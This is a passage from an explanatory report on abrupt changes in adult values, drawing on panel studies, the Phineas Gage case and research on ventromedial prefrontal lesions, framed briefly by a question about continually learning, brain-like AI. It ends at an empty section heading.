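# Abrupt changes in adult values: conversion, radicalization, trauma and brain injury, and what they suggest about brain-like artificial learners

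## What is a value, and how much do adult values normally change?

In psychology, a value is a lasting, general priority, such as security, benevolence or independence, that guides many of a person's choices. People form most of their values in childhood and adolescence, and in adulthood these usually shift by small amounts over years. But some adults seem to acquire new values within days or months when they undergo a religious conversion, join an extremist movement, or suffer trauma or brain damage. Here, an abrupt change means a large change that happens quickly compared with the usual drift in adult values, so researchers need to know the usual rate of drift to recognise one.

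The question also matters for artificial intelligence. Engineers may one day build a learner that uses the brain's principles of learning and motivation and never stops learning, so its values could change after testing. The human cases offer some evidence on whether such changes would come gradually and with warning, or abruptly.

### Values, desires, attitudes and traits

Most current research follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who in *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. How a person ranks values matters more than which ones they hold, since nearly everyone thinks well of both safety and freedom.

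An attitude is narrower than a value. It is a judgement about a specific action, object or situation, and one value can influence many attitudes. In the European Social Survey of 2002–3, more than 35,000 people said whether they agreed that gay people should be free to live as they wish. Those who prized conformity and tradition tended to disagree, and those who prized universalism and hedonism tended to agree. A desire is a motivation towards a specific thing or outcome, such as owning a motorbike. Buying the motorbike satisfies the desire, but the value of excitement can't be satisfied once and for all.

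*Sixteen going on sixty six* (2019) defines personality traits as relatively enduring, automatic patterns of thought, feeling and behaviour. Traits describe what someone is like, whereas values are what that person considers important, so a timid man may value adventure. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) measured the values and traits of 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart. They found that the more important a value was to people, the more stable it tended to be, while strong traits were no more stable than weak ones. A person's most important values are therefore the least likely to change ordinarily, which makes a sudden change in them more remarkable.

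Schwartz's theory has ten basic values:

| Value | Central goal | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
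| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

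Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, following the order of the table and joining its ends so that universalism sits next to self-direction. Neighbouring values share a motivation, and values on opposite sides conflict because an action that serves one tends to obstruct the other. Two axes summarise the pattern: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. Schwartz (2022) describes conflicts such as power against universalism, or tradition against hedonism, as near-universal. Samples from 67 nations support the structure, and when local researchers in 18 countries added items they thought the list had missed, no eleventh value emerged. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided the same circle into 19 narrower values in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*.

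Researchers can use the circle to check claims that a person's values have changed. A person who comes to care much more about tradition should also care less about stimulation. If one value rises in a supposed transformation but its opposites stay the same, something other than a reordering of priorities may have happened.

The theory also roughly explains why values drift. People come to give more weight to values their circumstances let them pursue and less to values their circumstances block. For example, workers whose jobs give them freedom of choice come to value self-direction more and conformity less. Security and power follow the opposite pattern, becoming more important during hardship and less important when life is comfortable.

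### Two ways to be stable

"Did values change?" can mean two things, and the answers can differ. Mean-level change is a shift in a group's average score on a value. Rank-order stability is how well people keep their positions relative to one another between two measurements, expressed as a correlation. A correlation of 1 means everyone kept their place, and 0 means the earlier order doesn't help predict the later one. Suppose four people rate the importance of security from 0 to 10.

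| | Anna | Bashir | Carla | Daniel | Average | Rank correlation with first rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rating | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 | – |
| Later, if everyone rises by one | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Later, if Anna and Daniel swap | 8 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 5 | −0.8 |

In the middle row, the average has moved but everyone's ranking is the same. In the last row, two people have changed drastically without moving the average, so a study that reports only averages can miss the abrupt changes this report is about.

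Adult panels, which measure the same people repeatedly, mostly find slow change on both counts. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and judged their priorities "highly stable", except that among women the stability of conservation values peaked at age 50 and then declined. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, tested 270 people, aged 20 to 28 at the start, three times at four-year intervals. Rank-order correlations averaged 0.69 over the first interval and 0.77 over the second, so the participants' values were still settling in their twenties.

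*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) tracked 1,599 people in a Dutch panel from 2008 to 2020 and found lower figures. The correlations averaged 0.53 between neighbouring waves, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the full twelve years. Baby-boomers were the steadiest generation over the twelve years (0.47) and Millennials the least steady (0.34).

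Much of the gap between a correlation of 0.44 and a perfect 1 is noise. People tick boxes carelessly, or answer differently after a bad week. Smallenbroek and Stanciu's *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* cites retest correlations averaging 0.75 over only six weeks, when few people can have revised their priorities. Noise can be separated from drift by comparing short and long gaps. If steady drift were the only cause, the correlations for successive gaps would multiply, and six gaps at about 0.53 would leave roughly 0.02 after twelve years. The Dutch panel kept 0.44. *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019), a post on the researcher's blog Replication Index, applies the same reasoning to personality. Neuroticism correlated 0.78 and 0.80 over two successive intervals, which would multiply to 0.62, yet it correlated 0.72 over the whole span. If noise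 is constant and drift is steady, the Dutch averages imply a true twelve-year stability of around 0.8. That is a rough estimate, but it fits the other panels better than the raw figure does.

Some attitudes seem to be as stable as values, which doesn't fit the textbook contrast between deep values and shallow attitudes. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* reports that values were nearly as stable as personality traits over three years. But *Stability and change in New Zealanders' political party support*, by Satherley, Osborne and Sibley, reports two-year correlations of 0.58 to 0.84 for support of particular parties. Party support is an attitude, and it was at least as stable as the Dutch values. It may be unusually stable for an attitude, and questions about it are easier to answer consistently than questions about abstract goals.

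Leijen and colleagues also correlated each person's ranking of nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The median correlation was 0.70, but a quarter of participants fell below 0.47, and the lowest score was −0.97, an almost complete reversal. Some of those reversals must come from people who misread the scale, and a twelve-year comparison cannot show when the rest changed. Still, the average can be stable even if a minority of people change a lot.

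Little is known about which adults end up in that minority. In *Value incoherence precedes value change*, Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024) studied 7,126 children and adolescents and found that those whose priorities fitted the circle worst at the start, for instance because they ranked opposed values equally high, changed more afterwards.

Slow changes in values add up over decades. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German panels lasting 18 and 26 years and found that all values were still changing up to about age 40. With age, people placed more importance on self-transcendence and conservation and less on self-enhancement.

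### Do events speed it up?

*Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, a systematic review of 25 adult samples, reports moderate to high rank-order stability in values, even through potentially life-changing transitions. The changes were small and rarely matched what theory predicted.

Pop and David (2026), in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, pooled 35 studies and found an average shift of 0.33 standard deviations, a small effect. With the passage of time alone, values shifted by 0.28 to 0.46 depending on the group of values, about as much as with education, migration and most of the other events they examined. The pooled number deserves little weight. Results varied so widely across studies that Pop and David decline to treat it as a general effect, and several of their categories rest on two or three samples, including war, for which the estimate is much larger. Their figures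 are also positive for every group of values, although opposed groups cannot all rise relative to one another. The figures therefore seem to measure the size of shifts regardless of direction, which random error inflates. A before-and-after difference means little without a comparison group that only got older.

The 2008 financial crisis is the best-measured example of a shock to a whole population. In *Changes in Young Europeans' Values During the Global Financial Crisis*, Sortheix, Parker and colleagues (2019) compared the answers of 54,931 people aged 16 to 35 in 16 countries, using seven rounds of the European Social Survey from 2002 to 2014. They counted the rounds up to 2008 as before the crisis and the later three as after it. They expected insecurity to push people towards self-protection, so they predicted that conservation and self-enhancement values would rise and openness to change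 would fall.

Much of that happened, but the changes were small. Tradition rose by 0.08 standard deviations and security by 0.06, while self-direction fell by 0.10, hedonism by 0.08 and stimulation by 0.06. Benevolence, or concern for people one is close to, rose most, by 0.25. The average young person after the crisis would have stood at about the 60th percentile of the earlier generation on benevolence and the 52nd on security. Universalism did not change. The predicted general rise in power and achievement did not occur. Power rose only where governments spent little on welfare and fell where they spent a lot. In the low-spending countries, power, achievement and conformity jumped right after the crisis and then fell back, whereas the shifts in benevolence, tradition and security seemed to last.

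Each round of the survey questioned different people, so the study shows mean-level change between cohorts but not whether any individual changed. All sixteen countries went through the same years, so the measured effect would include anything else that happened to young Europeans after 2008, although the results held after controlling for unemployment and income. The survey measured each value with only two or three questions, so the scores were noisy. The study still gives a useful sense of scale, since a continent-wide shock moved most average priorities by a tenth of a standard deviation or less.

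### What can pass for a change of values

Suppose a cautious accountant of fifty starts to gamble. If his values have changed, he now puts excitement above security in general, so he also lets his insurance lapse, takes up climbing and thinks his old caution was a mistake. But three other changes could also lead him to gamble.

He may have developed a new desire for gambling itself. He thinks about it at work and plans his evenings around it, but he stays careful about everything else, and the desire may never change his other priorities.

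Or he may have been tempted to gamble for thirty years and held back. If illness or drink weakens his restraint, he will act on that impulse. Psychologists call this disinhibition. A history of temptation would suggest it, and so would clumsy, unplanned acts that he regrets the next morning.

Or he may now believe he has found a system that wins. In that case he still wants a safe retirement, but has changed his mind about how to get it. Convincing proof that the system fails should make him stop playing, but it would make little difference to a man who had come to love the game itself.

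These are not cleanly separate, and Schwartz's definitions show why. Restraint is the goal of conformity, one of his ten values, so an uninhibited person may have stopped caring how other people react, or may still care but be unable to stop himself. What he thinks of his behavior when he is calm helps to show which is true. Schwartz also counts values as beliefs about what is desirable, so we have to distinguish them from beliefs about how the world works.

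Questionnaires are poor at distinguishing a change in values from a change in restraint or beliefs. The European survey describes a person to whom something is important, such as success, and asks "How much is this person like you?" Someone who has lost restraint may say he is like a thrill-seeker without having decided that thrills matter. A young European who rated security higher in 2010 may have changed her priorities, or may have kept them and concluded that the world had become more dangerous. Telling these cases apart takes evidence about what a person did across many situations and what they wanted beforehand.

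### Why the "before" has to come first

That last requirement is the hardest to meet. A prospective study measures people before and after the event, whereas a retrospective report is the changed person's later account of what they were like before. That person may have reasons to exaggerate the change or deny it.

Foad, Maio and Hanel (2021), in *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, asked 934 people in four studies to rate their past, present and future values. Participants saw their values as changing, but the changes younger participants described did not follow the circle's trade-offs. Changes that researchers have recorded over time do follow them, with opposed values moving in opposite directions. Foad and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson that people report more change over the past ten years than they expect over the next ten.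 Both results are reasons not to treat people's memories of their earlier values as measurements, although neither proves the memories wrong, since nobody compared them with records made at the time.

A prospective design can also show whether people differed from the start. Smallenbroek and colleagues describe a study in which Anat Bardi and her co-workers measured the values of English police trainees before training and again nine months later. The results were consistent with self-selection, meaning that recruits had chosen a career that suited values they already held. A researcher who measured them only after training could easily have attributed those values entirely to the training.

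Prospective studies lose participants, and those who stay may be unusual. Smallenbroek and Stanciu raise this concern about the 1,599 Dutch participants who answered every wave of a panel, and their own analysis of the same panel includes 10,860. The larger problem is that few people fill in a values questionnaire shortly before a conversion or a brain injury. Researchers can measure students before university or recruits before training, but for conversions and brain injuries, evidence of the person's earlier values usually comes from relatives, doctors' notes or the person's own memory.

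## Did Phineas Gage's values change?

Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman, is the best-known example of a person whose character changed after a brain injury. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through his head. He lived for another eleven and a half years, but his friends said he was "no longer Gage". Many later writers have said that a responsible, considerate man stopped caring about other people, which would be an abrupt change of values. They rely on a handful of short documents, and nobody assessed Gage's character before the accident.

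### The accident and the doctors

On 13 September 1848 Gage, then 25, was packing gunpowder into a drilled hole to blast rock near Cavendish, Vermont, when a spark set it off. The tamping iron he was using, a pointed rod about 1.1 metres long that weighed 6 kilograms, entered below his left cheekbone, passed behind his left eye and came out through the top of his head. John Martyn Harlow, a local doctor, treated him. *Recovery from the Passage of an Iron Bar through the Head*, which Harlow read to the Massachusetts Medical Society in 1868, reports that Gage spoke within minutes and walked up the stairs of his hotel with a little help. He then had delirium, an abscess and several days of near-coma, but by mid-November he was out in the street every day.

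Macmillan (2008), in *Phineas Gage*, counts only four primary sources on the case: two reports by Harlow, one by a Harvard surgeon and an entry in a museum catalogue. Nearly everything known about the change in Gage's character comes from fewer than 200 words in Harlow's 1868 paper. Harlow published them almost twenty years after the behaviour they describe and eight years after Gage's death.

Harlow's first report, in 1848, dealt mostly with the wound and its treatment. *Phineas among the phrenologists* (Barker, 1995) finds only one observation in it about Gage's thinking. Gage misjudged size and money, and would not have taken $1,000 for a few pebbles from an old river bed. Harlow promised to describe Gage's "mental manifestations" later.

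Henry Jacob Bigelow, professor of surgery at Harvard, doubted the story and paid for Gage to come to Boston, where he observed him for about two months in the winter of 1849–50. Bigelow wrote in *Case of Recovery from the Passage of an Iron Bar through the Head* that Gage was "quite recovered in his faculties of body and mind", apart from the loss of sight in one eye. Most American doctors believed this for the next eighteen years. Barker found 14 comments on the case in American medical journals before 1868. Eleven drew on Bigelow, and none of the eleven mentioned any mental deficit.

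The 1868 paper describes Gage in April 1849, when he returned to Cavendish and asked for his old job. The contractors had thought him their most capable foreman but refused to take him back. Harlow called him fitful, irreverent and at times grossly profane, "which was not previously his custom". Gage showed little deference to others, resented advice that went against his wishes, and kept making plans that he dropped as soon as he had arranged them. People who knew him before the injury had thought him a shrewd, well-balanced man who was persistent in carrying out his plans. "In this regard his mind was radically changed," Harlow wrote, so much so that his friends said he was "no longer Gage". In context, "no longer Gage" seems to refer mainly to his lost balance and persistence, rather than to his morals.

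Both doctors had theories that may have influenced what they saw. Phrenologists held that each character trait had its own organ in the brain. Barker shows that Harlow studied under a professor who treated phrenology with respect, and that he seems to have helped organise lectures on it. Bigelow had attended lectures by a leading opponent of phrenology, who taught that damage to the cerebral hemispheres left the intellect intact. Macmillan thinks early reports of a full recovery probably meant only that Gage's muscles and senses worked normally. If so, Bigelow's article is weak evidence against a change in manners.

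Harlow did not invent the change in hindsight either, since a description of it was in print seventeen years before his 1868 paper. In 1851 the *American Phrenological Journal* reported that Gage had become so "gross, profane, coarse, and vulgar" that decent people found his company intolerable. Barker thinks the information probably came from Harlow himself, through a travelling lecturer, so it is not independent testimony.

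### A coach driver in Chile

After he failed to get his job back, Gage exhibited himself and his iron in New England towns and at Barnum's American Museum in New York. He then worked for about eighteen months at a livery stable in New Hampshire before going to Chile with a man who was starting a coach line. Harlow dated his departure to 1852, but an envelope with a message apparently in Gage's hand suggests he was still in the United States in August 1854, so he may have spent about five years in Chile rather than seven. In Chile he looked after horses and often drove a heavily loaded six-horse coach.

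Macmillan's University of Akron page, *Psychosocial Adaptation*, reconstructs Gage's job as a coach driver from an 1860 advertisement. The coach from Valparaíso to Santiago left at 4 a.m. and took 13 hours to cover 110 miles. A driver had to see to the horses, load luggage, collect fares and keep the passengers comfortable, and Gage had to do this in a country whose language he didn't know when he arrived. Nobody recorded him doing these things, so these duties are inferred from the job.

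Macmillan's colleague Matthew Lena did find one witness, Henry Trevitt, a doctor who lived in Valparaíso in 1858–9. Trevitt said he knew Gage well and that Gage had "no impairment whatever of his mental faculties". But Trevitt had not known him before the accident, and he may have meant only that Gage's intellect was sound. Gage's years of employment are better evidence, because a man who dropped every plan as soon as he made it could hardly have kept such a job for long.

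Macmillan and Lena propose that Gage made a "social recovery", gradually relearning lost social and personal skills because his work gave each day a fixed structure. They suggest that he could follow the timetable and attend to the horses' needs, and so relied less on his own planning. Rehabilitation programmes for brain injury use the same principle. University of Akron also cites a woman with severe frontal damage who behaved without inhibition for ten years, then learned to run a household by following a written list of tasks in the same order every day. In a passage quoted in Mind Hacks' *The rehabilitation of Phineas Gage* (2010), Macmillan and Lena accept that Gage may not have fully returned to his former self, but conclude that he came much closer than people commonly believe.

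Harlow knew about Gage's years in Chile and still judged his mental recovery "only partial". But Harlow doesn't report examining Gage after April 1849. His later information came largely from Gage's mother, who had seen her son again only in the last year of his life, when he was ill.

### What the rod destroyed

No one examined Gage's brain after his death. His family let Harlow have the skull, and researchers have used it ever since to estimate the path of the rod. *Neuroscience still haunted by Phineas Gage* (Macmillan and Jarrett, 2012) describes the main attempts since 1982.

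| Researchers | Method | Estimated damage |
|---|---|---|
| Bigelow, 1850 | Drilled the path through an ordinary skull | Mostly left, some right |
| Harlow, 1868 | Inspected Gage's skull | Left |
| Tyler and Tyler, 1982 | Two-dimensional CT scans of Gage's skull | Mostly left, some right |
| Hanna Damasio and colleagues, 1994 | Reshaped a model of another skull to fit Gage's measurements | Both sides |
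| Ratiu and colleagues, 2004 | Three-dimensional CT model of Gage's skull | Left |
| Van Horn and colleagues, 2012 | Fitted averaged scans of 110 men's brains into the 2004 model | Left, with indirect effects on the right |

The disagreement matters because of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, which is involved in valuing options. If Gage lost it on both sides, he would resemble the modern patients Damasio and colleagues compared him to. If he lost it only on the left, the intact right side might help explain his recovery.

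The 2004 reconstruction is the most credible because Ratiu and colleagues modelled the real skull. They noticed that the entry hole was narrower than the rod, so the skull must have hinged open to let it through and then closed again. This placed the exit to the left of the midline. Working from that model, Van Horn's team estimated that the rod damaged about 4% of the cortex's grey matter and 11% of its white matter, the fibres that connect brain regions. They assumed that Gage's brain resembled the average of 110 living men's brains.

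Scans of Gage's skull can't establish exactly which parts of his brain were damaged. As Macmillan points out, bone fragments, bleeding and infection would have destroyed tissue outside the rod's path, and nobody can know exactly how Gage's brain sat in his skull. The left frontal lobe was almost certainly damaged, but it is unclear whether the right one was.

### Other possible causes

Something besides the lost brain tissue may have changed Gage's behaviour. In 2007 Zbigniew Kotowicz argued that people shunned Gage because the accident had disfigured him, and that this explains much of his antisocial behaviour. Photographs identified since then and Gage's willingness to put himself on show count against the idea. Schleim (2022), in *Neuroscience Education Begins With Good Science*, thinks Kotowicz exaggerated, but notes that Gage would have looked far worse in the first months after the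 accident. Schleim also suggests that the shock of the injury could have affected him, and that the contractors' refusal to rehire him might have provoked the outbursts Harlow reported.

The refusal can't explain everything, because Harlow had already described Gage as capricious, childish and unwilling to accept restraint six months earlier, in his notes for 15 October 1848. Gage had only just come through the abscess and near-coma, so Harlow could have been describing the effects of illness rather than a lasting change. His account of April 1849 is stronger evidence of a lasting change, because by then he considered Gage physically recovered.

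Harlow also believed that Gage died of a progressive brain disease. Epileptic seizures began in February 1860 and killed him that May. (Harlow gave the year as 1861, but funeral records show it was 1860.) Between the early seizures, Gage moved from one employer to another and found fault with each. Such a disease may explain this restlessness, but not his behaviour in 1849, which came before years of steady work. The brain damage remains the most likely cause of the early change. *Personality change after traumatic brain injury*, a 2026 meta-analysis, finds that personality change is common after such injuries, although its link to the location of the damage is unclear.

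### The Gage of the textbooks

Later writers heavily embellished Harlow's 200 words. According to Macmillan's summary, modern accounts portray Gage as a quarrelsome, drunken bully who would not work and died penniless. By 1879, one author was already writing about Gage's drinking habits.

Schleim found 32 suitable scientific journal articles about Gage from 1994 to 2020 and set aside seven historical overviews that he could not easily score. Of the other 25, 23 described a change of personality and 13 emphasised behaviour typical of psychopathy, such as frequent lying, insults or violence. Only four reported that Gage found new work and had a fairly stable life, and one considered disfigurement and social exclusion as a cause. Textbooks also tend to leave out his recovery. The British Psychological Society's *What the textbooks don't tell you about Phineas Gage* (2015) reports Richard Griggs's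 study of 23 introductory psychology textbooks, 21 of which covered Gage. Four mentioned his years in Chile, three detailed his mental recovery, and one claimed that he lived for twenty years with the iron still in his head.

Harlow described no violence. The closest his paper comes to describing lying is a report from Gage's mother that Gage entertained his little nephews and nieces with invented stories of his adventures.

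*Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, published in 2026, repeats the retelling most relevant to values, that Gage apparently lost concern for other people's feelings and for his commitments to them. In Schwartz's circle of values, that would be a collapse of benevolence. But Harlow's remark that Gage showed little deference is about manners, and Gage's mother remembered him as especially fond of children and animals.

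### Values, desires or restraint?

Most of what Harlow described looks like disinhibition. Gage swore, lost patience and ignored advice. His stubbornness was probably not new, since Jackson called him "still very obstinate, as he always had been" in *A Descriptive Catalogue of the Warren Anatomical Museum* (1870). Gage also abandoned his plans, which is a separate problem because a man can control his temper and still be unable to stick to a goal.

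Some evidence suggests that Gage developed new desires. His mother said that he "conceived a great fondness" for pets and souvenirs, and that he kept the tamping iron with him for the rest of his life. However, she was grieving and recalling past events, and he might have become attached to the iron without any deeper change in his values, because it had passed through his head and later helped him earn a living.

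The best argument that Gage's values changed is that he became irreverent and stopped deferring to others, which may mean he no longer cared about conformity. If so, the values opposite conformity on the circle should have become more important to him, and he did take up travelling and showmanship, which Bigelow later said was "quite to his taste". But he also asked for his old job back, spent years in a job with a strict routine, and was "anxious to work" when he reached San Francisco. These choices suggest that he had not turned against duty and steady employment.

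His recovery supports the same conclusion. A daily timetable can make up for poor self-control or planning, but it gives a man no obvious reason to want the job. This argument is not conclusive, because people's values also adapt slowly to their work. The diagnosis of disinhibition is also uncertain. An essay republished by Bunk argues that theories of social disinhibition rely on case studies, and that the documentation for applying the label to Gage is flimsy.

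Whatever changed in Gage changed quickly. The injury took an instant, and within seven months the contractors no longer saw him as the foreman they had valued. Nobody could have predicted the change from his earlier character, because an accident caused it. Harlow quoted Gage on his injury and his hopes of returning to work, but did not record whether Gage regretted his outbursts once he was calm. That would have been the best clue to whether he had lost restraint or changed his priorities.

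## What do frontal lobe injuries do to what people care about?

Neurologists have tested the judgement of people with injuries comparable to Phineas Gage's and asked them what matters to them, which Gage's doctors never did. The best known of these patients is a man called EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985.

### A man who knew better

EVR was the comptroller of a home-building firm, a happily married father of two and a leader in his community. When he was 35, surgeons removed a large tumour from the lining of his brain, and he was left with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) report in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* that he then lost his job because he was unreliable and disorganised. Despite the objections of family and friends, he invested all his savings in a business with a former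 colleague whom the firm had fired, and he went bankrupt. His marriage ended, he had a short relationship with a disreputable partner, and he finally had to move in with his parents.

Yet EVR scored normally or better on almost every standard test of intelligence, language and attention. When given a social problem on paper, he could also list sensible options and say where each would lead. Damasio later recalled that EVR, after doing this at length, remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do.

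He also struggled with small decisions. Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023), in *Economic and social values in the brain*, quote the 1985 report on how he tried to choose a restaurant. He spent hours comparing seating plans, menus and management, drove to each place to see how busy it was, and still could not decide.

Eslinger and Damasio called EVR's condition "acquired sociopathy", but it is hard to identify a new value that he acquired. He went on seeking work, a business and a partner, much as he had before, though he pursued them badly. He also found it hard to choose at all, whereas if he had come to prize excitement over security, he should have chosen exciting things readily.

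### Knowing what is right and being moved by it

Damasio explains this with the somatic marker hypothesis. When an action turns out badly, the body reacts, for example with sweating or a faster heartbeat. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex links that reaction to the situation. When the person later considers something similar, the brain partly re-creates the reaction, which marks the option as bad and steers the person away from it. Someone who has lost the link can still explain why an option is bad, but the thought doesn't deter them.

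The main evidence comes from a card game, the Iowa Gambling Task. Players draw from four decks. Two pay large sums but cost even more in occasional losses, and the other two pay less but leave the player ahead. Healthy players gradually move to the good decks and begin to sweat slightly just before reaching for a bad one. Schneider and Koenigs report that patients with ventromedial damage keep choosing the bad decks and don't show this anticipatory sweating.

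According to the hypothesis, such signals can guide people before they consciously know which decks are good. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (2004), Maia and McClelland questioned healthy players more closely as they played and found that they could say which decks were better earlier than Damasio's group had supposed. Conscious knowledge might therefore explain the players' choices without bodily signals. Damasio's group replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and had not measured skin responses. A later experiment, reported in *Go for broke* (2017), did measure skin responses, in healthy players who had to try to lose, which reversed the good and bad decks. Their anticipatory skin responses had no consistent effect on how often they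 drew from the wrong decks.

The game also requires players to reverse an early preference, because the bad decks look good at first. Patients with ventromedial damage are poor at reversals in other tasks, so they may fail this one because they are slow to revise what they have learned, regardless of their bodily responses.

These objections weaken Damasio's account of the mechanism, but not the evidence for a gap between what patients know and what they do. Maia and McClelland found this gap even in healthy players, who reported the best strategy more reliably than they followed it. Ventromedial damage seems to widen it.

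Messimeris and colleagues reviewed how these patients choose between foods, goods and sums of money. Their preferences vary more from one occasion to the next but remain orderly, so a patient who prefers A to B and B to C will usually prefer A to C. In one experiment, patients kept choosing a food after they had eaten their fill of it. Both results suggest that the damage makes a person's valuations less steady and slower to update, but neither suggests that it changes how they rank what matters.

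### Harming one person to save several

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, asked whether weaker feelings change moral judgements. They gave 50 short scenarios to six patients who had suffered damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain as adults, 12 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, and 12 healthy people. All six ventromedial patients had weak skin responses to emotionally charged pictures. Based on relatives' reports and interviews, a psychologist rated five of the six as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt.

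| Type of scenario | Number | Example | Did the ventromedial patients differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not moral | 18 | – | No |
| Moral, with remote harm | 11 | Diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one | No |
| Direct harm, easy to judge | 8 | Abandoning a baby to avoid caring for it | No, they always refused |
| Direct harm, hard to judge | 13 | Smothering one's baby to save several people | Yes, they agreed more often |

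In the 13 hard cases, the patients' odds of agreeing to the harm were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged group. If healthy people accepted a third of such actions, for example, the patients would accept about 70%. With only six patients, the estimate is imprecise, and the comparison with healthy people only just reached statistical significance. But the ventromedial group agreed more often in all 13 cases. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* lists later experiments with the same result. In one of them, patients lacked the skin response that healthy people show before they endorse such harm.

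The patients' behaviour in the Ultimatum Game counts against reading their dilemma answers as a sign that they had begun to care more about the general good, which would be a change of values. In this game one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Patients with ventromedial damage reject unfair offers unusually often, which leaves both players poorer. Koenigs and colleagues attribute the rejections to poorly controlled anger and the dilemma answers to a lack of feeling for the victim. They propose that the patients still knew two rules, to save as many people as possible and to avoid harming anyone, but that the second had lost its emotional force.

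*The role of social cognition in decision making* gives a further reason for caution. Players of the Ultimatum Game won or lost real money, whereas nobody had to act on the dilemmas. The patients' answers to the dilemmas may therefore be a poor guide to what they would do. That was true of EVR, who answered questions on paper quite differently from the way he lived.

### Injuries in infancy

All these patients had grown up with working frontal lobes, but neurologists at the University of Iowa also examined two young adults whose frontal lobes had been damaged in infancy. One was a 20-year-old woman who had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months. The other was a 23-year-old man who had had a frontal tumour removed at three months. Both had normal intelligence, college-educated parents and well-adjusted siblings. The woman stole, lied constantly, attacked people and neglected her baby. The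 man ran up debts, threatened people and did not support his child, and neither of them showed any guilt.

Adults with new ventromedial injuries rarely behave like this. The Iowa group had studied more than 25 such adults and found that they mostly harmed themselves. They also still knew how people ought to behave, which the two patients injured in infancy did not seem to have learned. Those two judged moral dilemmas largely by how to avoid punishment, as a ten-year-old might.

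Researchers later found the same contrast in a larger comparison. People whose ventromedial damage dated from childhood were more willing than others to approve of breaking moral rules or hurting someone for their own benefit. People injured as adults rejected such acts as firmly as healthy people did.

This part of the brain may therefore matter more for acquiring moral values than for keeping them. The evidence from infancy is thin because it rests heavily on two people. The man's injury was also confined to the right side and extended well beyond the ventromedial area. Still, the comparison helps explain why EVR kept his principles even though he lost so much of his former life. He had learned them over 35 years, and much of what he had learned was evidently stored in other parts of the brain.

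### Veterans and religion

The Vietnam Head Injury Study, which has followed American veterans for about fifty years, is the best place to look for evidence on whether frontal injuries change what people believe in. From 2008 to 2012, researchers assessed 134 men with penetrating head wounds and 35 uninjured veterans, and included questionnaires on religion. *The neural underpinning of religious beliefs* (Cristofori, Cohen-Zimerman and colleagues, 2022) summarises the results.

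The clearest figures are for how close the men felt to God. In *Brain networks involved in the influence of religion on empathy* (Cristofori, Zhong and colleagues, 2021), the 14 men with ventromedial damage averaged 0.57 on a standardised scale and the 31 uninjured men averaged −0.33, a large gap of about 0.9 standard deviations. But the 14 did not differ reliably from 15 men with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (the upper outer part of the frontal lobes) or from 17 men with damage further back. The injured men as a whole scored higher than the uninjured. Men with larger ventromedial wounds tended to feel closer to God, but the correlation was only 0.21. So having a serious head wound may have affected the scores more than its location did.

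The results on fundamentalism, the rigid holding of religious beliefs, are similar. Earlier work had linked it to the ventromedial area, but among the veterans, men with dorsolateral damage were about as fundamentalist as those with ventromedial damage. The effect of dorsolateral damage went together with less flexible thinking and less openness to new ideas. Evidence from uninjured people is mixed. Abu Raya, Ogunyemi and colleagues (2023), in *The neurobiology of openness as a personality trait*, cite brain scans in which mentally rigid people used the ventromedial area less during tasks that required flexibility. But they also cite a finding that more open people tend to have a smaller right ventromedial area.

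The largest weakness is that nobody asked these men about religion before they were wounded. The army had tested only their intelligence. Cristofori and colleagues argue in their review that chance largely determines where a lesion falls, so groups should differ only because of their wounds. But groups of 14 can still differ considerably by chance. On the army's test, the men who later suffered ventromedial damage had averaged 53, against 71 for the uninjured men. That difference was not statistically significant, but the groups could also have differed in religion before the injuries.

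The men's answers also can't show how quickly any change happened, because they were about 63 when they gave them, some forty years after the war. If a wound did make a man more religious, he might have changed within a week or over decades of living with a disability. One questionnaire asked about mystical experiences at any time in the past, so some may have happened before the injury. Carvour, Radke and French (2025) add in *A review of the neuroscience of religion* that most research on brain injury and religion relies on Vietnam veterans, and that nobody has repeated it with veterans of other wars.

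### Networks instead of single sites

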